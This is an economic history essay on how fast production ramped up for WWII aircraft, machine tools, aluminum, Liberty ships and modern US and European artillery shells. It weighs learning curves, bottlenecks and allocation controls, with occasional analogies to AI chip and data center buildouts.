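Britain and France were already paying to expand American aircraft factories before Roosevelt's call in May 1940, the usual starting point for the aircraft ramp. They ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and about 6,000 more in April and May 1940. By the end of June they had committed $72 million to enlarging factories and speeding up production, and Britain added another $51 million by February 1941. The official history estimates that the expansion they financed brought forward the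 peak of US production by as much as a year.

That is a lot of time for $123 million, which was only about 3% of what the United States went on to spend on aircraft plants. But the money came early, when there was little other investment. It paid for 6.3 million square feet of floor space, equal to about two-fifths of the industry's growth in floor space from the start of 1939 to the start of 1941.

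A rough check suggests a smaller head start of six months, because without that space the industry would have begun 1941 with about as much room as it actually had in mid-1940. This estimate could be too high, because it assumes that American companies would not have built any of the space themselves. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the experience that companies gained and treats all floor space alike. Allied orders roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American program began, and officials expected engines to be the main bottleneck. A head start of a year is plausible, but as an upper limit.

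### When to start the clock

Aircraft production peaked 27 months after Pearl Harbor, 46 months after Roosevelt's call, and about six years after the first large Allied orders. The count could also start in the spring of 1939, when the Air Corps launched a program for 5,500 planes. That seems too early for a crash program because, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official history, the government took no further decisive steps until May 1940.

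The best starting date for measuring the lag from funding to peak output is when the buyer first commits money on the scale of the eventual ramp. For aircraft, that is roughly May 1940. Counting from Pearl Harbor makes the aircraft lag look much too short, because the government had already paid for many of the factories by then. For rubber, Pearl Harbor is about right, since the contracts of May 1941 covered only 5% of the capacity planned a year later.

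Measured from these dates, and from the letter of intent for Willow Run, all three cases took between three and four years to reach peak output. They reached half their peak in about two to two and a half years, which is arguably the more useful figure because falling demand affected it less. The aircraft figures count planes. By weight, aircraft output probably passed half its peak a few months later, in early 1943.

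The table gives lags in months. Only yearly totals are available for rubber, so the table puts its first output in mid-1942 and its peak in mid-1945.

| Case | Clock starts | To first output | To half of peak | To peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US military aircraft | Allied orders, spring 1938 | already producing | about 54 | about 71 |
| All US military aircraft | Roosevelt's call, May 1940 | already producing | about 29 | 46 |
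| All US military aircraft | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | already producing | about 10 | 27 |
| Average new assembly plant | Start of construction | 18 | – | 31 (full operation) |
| Willow Run | Letter of intent, February 1941 | 19 | about 30 | 37–42 |
| Willow Run | Groundbreaking, April 1941 | 17 | about 28 | 35–40 |
| Synthetic rubber (GR-S) | First plan, November 1940 | about 20 | about 36 | about 56 |
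| Synthetic rubber (GR-S) | First contracts, May 1941 | about 14 | about 30 | about 50 |
| Synthetic rubber (GR-S) | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | about 7 | about 23 | about 43 |

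## Machine tools, metals and the allocation of scarce inputs

Much of the wait for a new arms factory was for machine tools, the power-driven machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal to shape. Nearly every engine, gun and vehicle has metal parts that must fit closely, so every arms program needed these machines before it could make anything. Rosenblatt (2018), a popular history of the mobilization, reports that forming the cylinder barrels of one type of aircraft engine took 88 separate machine tools. Two of the factories that the car maker Studebaker ran for the government needed 3,500 machine tools each.

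Toolmakers could not easily copy their customers' methods. Skilled workers built most new machine tools one at a time, and they needed existing machine tools to do it.

### Did tool output rise fiftyfold?

Annual US machine-tool output appears to have grown about sixfold in dollar terms during the war, not 50-fold as is commonly claimed. Toolmakers delivered $200 million of tools in 1939, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. Their trade association, cited in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, put output at $450 million in 1940 and $775 million in 1941, and expected $1.5 billion in 1942. The industry seems to have missed that forecast. Shipments averaged $100 million a month, or $1.2 billion a year, from April 1942 to June 1943, according to *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013).

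For a 50-fold rise, output in the base year would have to be about $25 million, a quarter of the average for 1929 to 1938. Only the bottom of the Depression could fit, most likely 1932, when US metalworking output as a whole was 23% of its 1929 level. Rosenblatt's machine counts show a smaller rise, with 307,000 tools for 1942, 9 times the figure for 1938 and 31 times the yearly figure for 1931 to 1934.

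Official statements were inconsistent too. In December 1942 the War Production Board (WPB), the federal agency directing war production since January, announced that tool output was 15 times that of 1939, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), a New Zealand press report. From a base of $200 million, that would be $3 billion a year. But the board also said it would need nine months to fill just over $1 billion of outstanding orders, which implies about $1.3 billion a year. The 15x figure makes more sense if the base was the prewar average of $100 million. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* gives the wartime increase as more than six times, which matches the dollar figures.

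Sixfold growth in three years is about 1.8x a year, while the number of military aircraft grew 22-fold over the same period, or 2.8x a year. Arms makers could grow faster than their toolmakers because machine tools last for decades, and the country's metalworking plants already had about 900,000 of them in 1940. By the end of 1944 they had 1.5 million, about 70% more, while metalworking output had grown 4.6-fold since 1939.

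Output per tool therefore more than doubled. Some of the gain came from new and better machines, but much of it probably came from using old ones more, since the Depression had left many idle. A chip factory that already runs day and night has no such slack, so its growth depends much more on new tools from suppliers such as ASML.

Having plenty of tools did not guarantee fast growth either. Germany had slightly more machine tools than the United States before the war and at its end, but its metalworking output only doubled from 1939 to 1944. German plants ended the war with 47% more tools per worker. Germany was also under heavy bombing and relied on half-starved forced laborers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools.

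### How the shortage eased

Foreign orders helped start the expansion, as they did for aircraft. Near the start of the war in Europe, Time reported that exports, normally 20 to 25% of tool output, had probably risen to almost half. Some toolmakers were already working around the clock. In April 1941 Roosevelt urged the whole industry to work 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

Hiring contributed more than longer hours could. The industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, while the value of its deliveries roughly quadrupled. A shortage of skilled toolmakers probably limited further growth. Time reported that deliveries had reached $100 million a month by Pearl Harbor. They averaged no more than that over the following year and a half, although the WPB had asked for $166 million a month in 1942.

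Toolmakers were also reluctant to expand. Many had paid for new plants during the First World War and had nothing to make in them afterwards. The Defense Plant Corporation, which was already financing aircraft factories, took over much of this risk. It paid for 35 new machine-tool plants and placed pooled orders for tools ahead of need, paying 30% of the price in advance. A toolmaker could then start building a machine before anyone knew which arms factory would use it, without the risk of being left with it.

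Rosenblatt says that the corporation lent the industry $1.3 billion in 1942. That is about equal to the industry's whole output for the year, so the figure is probably the value of the orders the government backed rather than the cash it advanced.

New designs also increased each machine's output. Toolmakers built single-purpose machines that worked quickly and needed little skill to run. One drilled and finished a set of holes in an aircraft engine's crankcase in 23 minutes, down from 2 hours and 12 minutes.

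Such custom machines were probably a small part of the total. In surveys by the trade magazine American Machinist, which Ristuccia and Tooze use, only 2.6% of US machine tools in 1945 were outside the standard types. The larger change was in the mix of standard types. The number of turret lathes, which a beginner can run with levers once a skilled worker has set them up, more than doubled between 1940 and 1945. The number of ordinary engine lathes, which need more skill, rose by about half.

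### Why tools peaked before weapons

Machine-tool output peaked in 1942, according to *American Machinist*, while munitions output was still rising. The table compares the two with total spending on new plants and equipment. The munitions figures are in constant 1943 prices, and most come from the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945).

| Year | Machine tools, $ billion | New plants and equipment, $ billion | Munitions, $ billion |
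|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.45 | – | 2.8 |
| 1941 | about 0.8 | 16.7 | 8.5 |
| 1942 | about 1.2–1.3 | 21.8 | 31.6 |
| 1943 | below 1942 | 15.0 | 56.4 |
| 1944 | below 1942 | 9.3 | 61.3 |

Part of the gap is the time it takes to put tools to use. Time magazine reported in 1942 that most weapons then in use had left the factory six months earlier. The plants that made them had opened in 1941, with tools ordered in late 1940.

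The other reason is that tool sales depend much more on how fast factories are growing than on how much they make. Suppose a factory has 100 tools, replaces 5% of them each year, and wants to double its capacity. It buys 105 tools that year. If it then stops growing, it buys 10 the next year. Tool sales have fallen by about 90%, while the factory's output is at its highest. This also gave toolmakers good reason to fear expansion, even in the middle of a war.

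By July 1944 the WPB was letting toolmakers accept ordinary civilian orders. A fall in equipment sales is a sign that capacity will soon grow more slowly, but output may keep rising for a year or more.

### Aluminum

Planners badly underestimated how much metal the war would take. In 1939 a board of businessmen advised Roosevelt that the country did not need more steel or aluminum capacity. Gropman reports that the military estimated it would need 25,000 tons of copper for the first two years of a war, when the real requirement was nearly 1 million.

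Alcoa, the main US aluminum producer, was slow to expand until the Defense Plant Corporation offered it good profits at little risk. With government financing, US aluminum capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943. The War Production Board reported that aluminum ingot output grew from 807 million pounds in 1941 to 1,413 million in 1942 (1.8x) and 2,361 million in 1943 (1.7x). But the same report elsewhere gives the 1943 peak as 1.8 billion pounds, so the yearly figures probably include metal recovered from scrap.

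From 1941 to 1943 the total weight of airframes produced rose eightfold, while output of aluminum, their main metal, rose 2.9-fold. Airframe weight was equal to 10% of aluminum output in 1941 and 28% in 1943. The comparison is rough, because planes contain other materials and cutting parts wastes metal, but it suggests that about half of the growth came from making more aluminum and half from diverting it from other uses. AI companies could get more logic wafers by diverting them from other uses, but hardly any more high-bandwidth memory.

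The shortage turned into a surplus by late 1943, and in 1944 producers closed about half of the country's ingot capacity. The swing was more extreme for magnesium, which was used in incendiary bombs. Output in 1944 was nearly 50 times that of 1939, but the government planned to cut monthly production from a peak of 42 million pounds to 7.5 million in 1945.

Cutting production could leave suppliers unable to expand again quickly. In the summer of 1944 aircraft companies expected the war in Europe to end soon and ordered less aluminum sheet, so the sheet mills let workers go. When Germany counterattacked in December, the mills could not rehire quickly enough to meet the new demand.

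### How priority ratings failed

At first the government tried to allocate scarce materials with priority ratings. An agency rated each contract by urgency, from A-1 to A-10, then B and C, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. According to *General Priorities Program*, a volume in the official history of the atomic bomb project, machine tools had a separate ranking called urgency standings.

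*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996) describes how the rating system broke down. An official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it ran late, so officials had a reason to rate everything A-1. Contractors, who could rate their own orders to suppliers, did the same. If a steel mill could make 100 tons a week and had A-1 orders for 150, it could no longer use the ratings to choose among them, and lower-rated orders might never be filled.

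In November 1941 the government split the A-1 priority rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added still higher ones. The basic problem remained, because a rating gave an order a place in the queue without limiting how much anyone could order. A March 1942 memo by the economist Simon Kuznets may have been the first to identify the wider problem that the military's plans added up to more than the economy could produce.

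The WPB then tried the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its contracts and stocks, and the board decided how much material the manufacturer could buy. The plan covered a long list of materials, and the board had too few staff to process the reports.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1942 the WPB announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Most weapons needed at least one of these metals, so limiting the metals would also limit demand for all other inputs. If the Army got enough steel for only 800 of the 1,000 tanks it wanted, it would have to stop ordering engines and hiring workers for the other 200.

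The plan worked in five steps.

1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army, the Navy or the office responsible for civilian supply, estimated how much of each metal it needed for the coming quarter.
2. The WPB compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor passed part of its share to its suppliers, using an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket.
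5. The mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the WPB.

Makers of common parts such as nuts and bolts, who sold to many buyers, got their allotments directly from the WPB. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, and the WPB expected a supply of 15.4 million. It allotted about 17 million, more than it expected the mills to make, perhaps to keep pressure on them. The agencies then passed on only 15.9 million to their contractors.

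The plan took a long time to set up, partly because few people who understood materials control were willing to move to Washington. It started operating partially in April 1943 and fully in July, with 14 claimant agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Full operation came more than three years after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes.

### Did the controls speed up the ramp?

Many historians have credited the plan with making the ramp possible. The most influential was Eliot Janeway, who pointed out in 1951 that munitions output almost doubled from 1942, before the plan, to 1943. The Army's official history compared the launch of the plan to D-Day.

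Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that this argument depends on using yearly totals. In the monthly figures, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Even if the plan caused all the later growth, it raised output by only about 16%. Statistical tests found that growth in most types of munitions sped up around January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Between those dates, growth sped up only for ammunition, in February 1943, before the plan was operating.

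The metal shortages were also ending. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminum output in October, as orders fell. Agencies and contractors left some of their allotments unused, which suggests metal was no longer scarce. During the plan's first two quarters, the office that allotted aluminum to aircraft makers seems to have avoided the plan by overstating its needs.

Some evidence points the other way. The WPB reported that backlogs of iron castings for trucks and engines, which the plan did not cover, were still growing in 1944, just as backlogs of rolled steel had grown before the plan. But foundries also paid low wages and were short of workers, so the lack of rationing may not have been the cause.

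Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the ramp was more like a gold rush. The government offered high prices, companies and workers rushed in, and output followed once the factories were ready. This fits the timing better than Janeway's account does, but the earlier controls may still have mattered. In October 1941 the government stopped nonessential building and banned copper from almost all civilian products, and by 1942 car production had almost ceased. These restrictions freed metal and factories just before munitions output began to grow faster, so they are a more plausible cause of the ramp than the Controlled Materials Plan.

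Alexander Field, the economic historian who criticized the rubber program, argues that wartime controls caused waste and lowered productivity. Ristuccia and Tooze found large productivity gains in metalworking. They say the results differ because Field looks at more of the economy and compares 1941 with 1948, which leaves out the wartime peak.

Both findings could be right. Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were only about 75% as efficient as similar civilian industries had been in 1939. Moving millions of workers into those plants would lower the economy's average efficiency even while each plant was improving. Any rapid switch to new products would have caused that loss, so it is weak evidence against the controls. The evidence of waste is stronger for the priority ratings, which encouraged companies to order more than they needed and hoard the excess.

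## Liberty ships and how much output rose through experience

A factory with enough tools and metal can still raise its output by getting better at the work. The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship. American yards had built about 2,500 of them to almost the same design by the end of 1944. The government recorded the labor that went into these ships, so researchers can check how much the yards gained from repetition.

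In June 1941 the US Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, authorized more than 300 Liberty ships, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). The ship was slow, 441 feet long, and carried about 10,800 tons. Its designers included only essential equipment and standardized the structural parts.

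Riveting steel plates meant drilling and lining up thousands of holes, so most Liberty yards welded them instead. Workers also assembled large sections in workshops, and cranes lifted them onto the berth where the hull took shape. The most efficient yards were built on waste land, with room for workshops beside the berths. Their cranes lifted 80 tons, four times the usual load, so workers could finish an entire deckhouse before laying the keel, the first part of the hull.

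Many of the yards were new. Shipyard employment on the Pacific coast rose from 18,400 in January 1940 to 592,900 in July 1943.

The table shows deliveries of all merchant ships in deadweight tons, which measure how much a ship can carry. Liberty ships made up 61.5% of the three-year total. Yards had delivered 1,782 of them by the end of 1943 and delivered another 720 in 1944.

| Year | Merchant ships, million deadweight tons | Annual multiplier | Average shipyard employment, million |
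|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 8.1 | – | 1.00 |
| 1943 | 19.3 | 2.4x | 1.66 |
| 1944 | 16.4 | 0.85x | 1.57 |

Monthly deliveries grew ninefold between January 1942 and May 1943, doubling about every five months, and then stayed roughly level until a final jump in December. The fall in 1944 is misleading, because the ships delivered that year weighed slightly more in total than those of 1943. More than a fifth of the 1944 tonnage was military types, which carry little for their size.

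Deliveries per worker rose about 1.45x in 1943, so hiring accounted for somewhat more than half of that year's growth. This is a rough estimate, because the employment figures include naval and repair work, and many people hired in 1942 worked on ships delivered in 1943. The evidence from 1944 is stronger. Shipyard employment fell 16% during the year, yet yards delivered about 30% more naval tonnage than in 1943 and slightly more merchant ships. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credited this largely to experience building the same or similar ships.

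### Labor hours, building time and the five-day ship

The next table follows yards through their successive ships. The first three rows are averages for the nine yards that had delivered at least 100 Liberty ships by October 1944. The last two rows cover only the four largest yards.

| Ships, in each yard's order of delivery | Labor hours per ship | Days from keel to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 1,067,000 | 205 |
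| 41st to 50th | 663,000 | 59 |
| 91st to 100th | 540,000 | 51 |
| 191st to 200th | 396,000 | 32 |
| 291st to 300th | 384,000 | 36 |

Over their first 100 ships, the nine yards cut building time by three-quarters but labor by only half. Building time fell further because the yards moved work from the berth to the workshops. Building a deckhouse before the keel is laid still takes labor, but it doesn't add to the ship's time on the berth.

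In November 1942, Henry Kaiser's yard in Richmond, California, launched the most famous Liberty ship, the Robert E. Peary, less than five days after laying its keel. No yard could have kept up this pace, which would have meant launching more than 70 ships a year from a single berth.

Much of the work on the Peary was done before the count of days began, because workers had already assembled many large sections. The count also stopped at launch, before the ship was fitted out. The yard gave this one ship far more workers and attention than it could give every ship. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 21 days from keel to delivery as the shortest time for any Liberty ship, so it seems to have left out the Peary, which was ready in about a week.

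A yard's output depends mostly on its total labor and the labor hours each ship takes. A yard with 20,000 people working 48 hours a week has 960,000 labor hours. If each ship takes 480,000, the yard can finish two a week, whether each ship spends five days on the berth or 50. Shorter building times raise output only if the yard is short of berths and has workers and steel to spare.

### Wright's learning curve

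In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described the learning curve in aircraft production. The usual formula is:

unit labor = a × N^(−b)

Here *N* is the number of units built so far, including the current one, *a* is the labor for the first unit, and *b* sets how quickly labor falls. Each doubling of *N* multiplies unit labor by 2^(−b). If labor falls 20% with each doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. At that rate, a yard that spends 1,000,000 hours on its first ship would spend 800,000 on its second, 640,000 on its fourth, 512,000 on its eighth and about 227,000 on its hundredth.

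Most of the gain comes early. Cumulative output doubles almost seven times between the first ship and the 100th, but only once more by the 200th. For productivity to keep rising at a steady rate, cumulative output has to grow exponentially. With a 20% learning curve, doubling cumulative output every year raises output per hour by 25% a year. Once production levels off, each doubling takes longer than the last.

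The Liberty yards fit this formula fairly well at first. Between the first ten ships and the 291st to 300th, labor per ship fell 12% per doubling in one of the four largest yards, 16% in two and 20% in the other, a wide range for yards building the same ship in similar numbers. The gains later faded. Between about the 200th and the 300th ship, average labor in the four yards fell only 3%, less than half of what the formula would predict even at 12% per doubling.

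### What else changed in the yards

Wright's formula attributes every improvement to experience, including improvements caused by other changes over the same months. The yards that built the most ships also kept adding equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics thought experience was among the most important reasons for the fall in labor hours, but argued that experience would not have been decisive without good sites, large cranes and all-welded construction.

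To separate these effects, Thompson (*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, 2001) used wartime records to compile new data on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. The estimated rate of learning depended on whether the calculation included the investment data.

If a yard doubles both its output per hour and its equipment per worker, and doubling the equipment would by itself raise output per hour 1.23x (a typical assumption in economics), then only the remaining 1.62x could be due to learning. A study without data on equipment would attribute the whole 2x to learning. Learning was still substantial by Thompson's estimates. Ilzetzki quotes two of his values for *b*, 0.26 and 0.21, which mean that each doubling of experience cut labor by about 16% or 14%.

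Thompson also found evidence that part of the yards' productivity gain came at the expense of quality. The best-known defect was cracking in the welded hulls. In 1944 a congressional subcommittee reported that structural failure had caused the loss of only five Liberty ships, and that some of these failures were beyond the builders' control, such as those from strain in extremely cold water. But this count leaves out the many cracked ships that yards could repair, and the building hours don't include the labor for those repairs.

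Repairs probably explain much less of the gain than equipment does. Even if one ship in five had later needed 100,000 hours of repairs, that would have added 20,000 hours to the average ship, or about 3%. The full harm from poor quality would be greater, because a ship under repair carries no cargo and a sinking can kill the crew.

### Did demand make aircraft plants more productive?

Even with good data on equipment, it is hard to tell whether large orders make a plant productive or productive plants get large orders. Ilzetzki found signs that earlier estimates for aircraft were distorted because the military sent more orders to plants that were already more productive.

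Ilzetzki's study covers 61 plants making 83 aircraft models and treats each of the 204 combinations of plant and model as a production line. Every month, plants reported the hours of labor that had gone into the last plane delivered, so researchers can compare labor per plane on the same line over time.

To isolate demand, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When the military needed more bombers, bomber lines across the country tended to get more orders, whatever their efficiency. Bomber output at all the other plants can therefore predict demand at one plant without depending on that plant's own performance. The method assumes that strategy determined the mix of fighters, bombers and other types, and that the military considered efficiency only when choosing which plants would make each type.

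In the final version of the study, published in 2024, a 1% increase in demand raised a line's total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) by 0.50% after 12 months and its output per hour by 0.51%. If this relationship holds for large changes, doubling a line's orders would raise its total factor productivity by about 41% within a year.

The result held when Ilzetzki controlled for investment in equipment, past production and other factors, with estimates for total factor productivity ranging from 0.38% to 0.55%. But a simple regression on the same data, without the strategy-based measure of demand, gives an effect close to zero, so the finding depends heavily on that measure being sound.

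The gains were larger where capacity was tight. A 1% increase in demand raised productivity by 0.27% in plants that used their capital less intensively than the median at the start of the war, and by 0.50% in the others. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with idle shifts can fill a large order by using them, while a busy plant has to pay for overtime or new floor space, so it saves more by finding a better method.

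Plants with slack still achieved more than half the gain of the busier plants, so pressure was not essential. The difference between the two groups is less certain than the overall effect. When Ilzetzki measured how busy plants were a year earlier, instead of at the start of the war, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Boeing's Seattle plant, one of the busiest, shows where these gains could come from. Its output of B-17 bombers per hour of labor rose by 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. Equipment and floor space per worker rose by only 60%, so capital explains a small part of the increase. Individual skill explains even less, because many of the experienced mechanics had enlisted or become supervisors, and some of their replacements had only a year or two of factory experience when the plant performed best. Managers divided assembly into smaller sections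 so that more people could work on a plane at once. They also closed the central store of finished parts and kept only 8 to 10 days' supply near the line.

Douglas's Santa Monica plant introduced three-dimensional drawings that beginners could read. North American's Kansas City plant rewarded good attendance and changed its shifts to give workers more time off, and absenteeism fell from 8.2% to 3.2%.

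There is little sign that quality suffered at the aircraft plants, unlike at the shipyards. If the plants had saved labor by doing worse work, the modification centers, which also repaired faults, should have needed more workers as the plants' productivity rose. Ilzetzki found almost no such relationship, although he could match only a few centers to a single plant.

The estimate of 0.50% probably shouldn't be applied to a whole industry. Aircraft output grew about 3.5-fold from January 1942 to its peak, which at that rate would imply a productivity gain of almost 90%, but the average plant gained only about 35% over the war. One likely reason for the difference is that Ilzetzki compared plants with each other. A single plant with a large order can hire managers away from its rivals or get help from car makers, but the plants can't all do this at once.

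### New designs and machine-paced work

A new design can undo much of what a factory has learned. In 1944 several yards switched from Liberty ships to the faster, more complicated Victory ships. The first 74 Victory ships of one cargo type averaged 850,000 labor hours each, more than twice what the four largest yards had needed for their 300th Liberty ships. Some of that labor went into the more complicated design, but the yards were also learning again. One yard cut its hours per ship by 37% between its first five Victory ships and its 31st and 32nd.

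Some experience did carry over. The first 16 ships of another Victory cargo type took an average of 668,000 hours each, fewer than the early Liberty ships had taken. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found a similar pattern at a commercial aircraft maker, where only part of the experience with one model carried over to others.

Benkard also found that experience faded with time. But *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found that forgetting in the Liberty yards was much slower than earlier studies had reported, and may not have happened at all. The yards had the advantage of building one design almost without a break.

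The gains in these plants were unusual. US manufacturing as a whole lost efficiency as factories switched products. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, total factor productivity in manufacturing fell 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, or about a tenth over the three years.

AI chip designers replace their products every year or two. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 units, and the labor needed per unit falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles. If it makes 250 each of four designs and no experience carries over, the last unit takes 56% more labor than if all 1,000 had been the same. The loss for chips is probably smaller, because several designs can share one manufacturing process, and a fab can keep improving that process's yield, the share of chips that work.

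The larger difference is that machines limit how fast a fab can produce. If a product takes 10 hours to make and 8 of those are machine time, halving the remaining 2 hours raises output by only 11%.

Data center construction is closer to shipbuilding, because crews do much of the work by hand and a company can build the same hall many times. The gains from repetition could be large, as long as new chips don't require a different power or cooling system before crews have learned the old one.

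## Shells, drones and vaccines since 2020

The ramps of the 1940s drew on idle machines, millions of people looking for work, and a government that could stop car production. Modern economies have less of all three, so production may not be able to grow as fast today. Three programs since 2020 provide more recent evidence. US output of artillery shells less than tripled in four years. Over roughly the same period, Ukraine's output of small attack drones grew from thousands to more than two million a year, and vaccine makers delivered billions of Covid-19 doses within about a year of the first approvals.

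### American artillery shells

The standard NATO howitzer shell is 155 mm across and about 60 cm long, and weighs around 45 kilograms. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US plants were making about 14,000 a month, just enough to cover what the Army and Marine Corps normally fired in training, according to Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025).

The table shows monthly output and the date by which the Army expected at the time to make 100,000 a month. The last row comes from the Pentagon's inspector general and the others from Army officials.

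| Date | Shells per month | Date then expected for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 14,000 | – |
| November 2023 | 28,000 | end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | 30,000 | summer 2025 |
| Late 2024 | 40,000 | December 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | none given |

The Army had been aiming for 80,000 shells a month by 2025 when the Pentagon also raised the target to 100,000, according to Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*. In February 2024 the Army added interim targets of 60,000 for that October and 75,000 for April 2025, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Output was about 40,000 a month on both dates. It had grown roughly 1.5x a year until it leveled off in late 2024.

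The figure of 36,000 for March 2026 seems to conflict with the 56,000 that the Army's head of acquisition gave Congress a month earlier, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). The inspector general's numbers for each plant, reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), may explain the difference. Two plants in Pennsylvania forge most of the steel shell bodies. In March, Scranton was making 15,000 a month and Wilkes-Barre 21,000, for a total of 36,000. If Scranton had met its target of 35,000, the total would have been exactly 56,000, so the higher figure was probably planned capacity. The lower figure seems to leave out about 10,000 bodies a month from a new Canadian plant, so actual output may have been closer to 46,000.

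The Army expected its three working plants to reach 71,000 shells a month by September 2026, but the inspector general gave no date for reaching 100,000, according to Vandiver (2026). The Army plans to get another 20,000 a month from a Texas plant that has so far failed, and 9,000 from new suppliers that should be ready by December 2028. On that plan, it would reach the full rate about three years late.

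That delay matters because the stockpile is depleted. According to the inspector general, the United States has given away, sold or fired in training more than 3.6 million shells since the war began (Altman 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). Replacing them at 36,000 a month would take more than eight years, even if no one used any in the meantime.

### Why American output stalled

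*Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* (Hurd, 2023) describes how a shell passes through several factories. Steel goes from Ohio to the Pennsylvania plants, which turn 2,000-pound rods into shell bodies. A plant in Iowa fills the bodies with explosives. Plants in Virginia and Tennessee make most of the propellant, which fires the shell out of the gun. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many shells can be made, and the same is true of the inputs to an AI cluster.

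Most of the early growth came from existing plants. Scranton went from one shift to three and ran almost around the clock, while the Army added machines and buildings. This roughly doubled output by late 2023. Further growth depended on new plants, most of which were late.

The first serious shortage was of propellant. US plants could not make the right grade of nitrocellulose, its main ingredient, so the Army imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. To get around the shortage, the Army revived an older type of propelling charge that uses a different grade, and it opened two more factories to make charges. Explosives were also a problem, because no US factory had made TNT since 1986 and the Army had been buying it from Ukraine and Russia.

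By 2026 the main shortage was shell bodies, the metal parts that the inspector general found to be "the limiting factor" (Army Times, 2026). In October 2025 the general in charge of ammunition had said the limiting factor was propelling charges. Both may have been right at different times, because the main bottleneck may have moved, as it did several times in aircraft production.

The worst delay was in Mesquite, Texas. In November 2022 the Army ordered a plant there that would make 30,000 shell bodies a month. The contractor was General Dynamics, which already ran the Scranton plant. To save time, the company bought machines that were available immediately but made for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt them to the longer and slightly heavier M795. Army officials knew that no one had shown the machines could meet US specifications, but they expected adapting them to be faster than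 waiting for new equipment.

The plant opened in May 2024. By March 2026, 40 months after the order, the Army had spent $469 million on the plant, which had not made any acceptable shell bodies. General Dynamics now plans to spend $200 million of its own money and replace the machines, which came from the Turkish company Repkon. Some wartime rubber plants failed in a similar way when they used second-hand equipment to save time.

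Mesquite accounts for only about half of the shortfall in shell bodies. Scranton was 20,000 a month below its target because it had trouble upgrading its equipment, and the Canadian plant was 5,000 a month below. The Army had also ordered bodies from the Canadian company in November 2022. Almost three years later, that plant was still working up to mass production, partly because new lines must pass demanding safety and performance tests.

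The Army is building more capacity to fill shells than it can use until production of shell bodies catches up. New plants in Arkansas and Kansas should help raise filling capacity to 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, about twice the number of bodies that the three working plants were due to make each month in 2026.

Late funding explains some of the delay. The Army awarded its first multi-year contract for 155 mm shells only in 2023, more than a year into the war. It said that reaching 100,000 depended on $3.1 billion that the White House had requested from Congress that autumn. Congress did not pass the bill until April 2024, when it provided about $6 billion for shells, according to Defense Daily's *Bush*.

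A lack of money doesn't explain the failures at Mesquite and Scranton. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, and Mesquite had its contract early. Poor planning may have contributed. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

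Production ramped up much faster in the 1940s. The Iowa plant began loading shells in 1941, within a year of the start of construction, and total US munitions output grew 3.7x in 1942. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) reports that the Army awarded a $635 million contract in August 2025 to replace Iowa's wartime production line. The Army did not break ground until 11 months later. The comparison is a little unfair, because the existing line still works and the United States is not fighting a war on that scale.

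### European shells

European output seems to have grown faster. An EU commissioner told the European Parliament in October 2025 that the bloc's production had risen from 300,000 shells in 2022 to 2 million in 2025, according to TASS's *EU supplied to Kiev about 1.6 mln munitions since early 2025* (2025). That would be growth of 1.9x a year, but TASS, the Russian state news agency, also quotes the commissioner giving 2023 as the base year, which would make it 2.6x. The EU's defense commissioner confirmed in February 2026 that output was above 2 million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026).

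Some of this may be capacity that factories are not fully using. The European Commission (2025) describes 2 million shells as an objective for annual production capacity, and officials don't always distinguish capacity from actual output.

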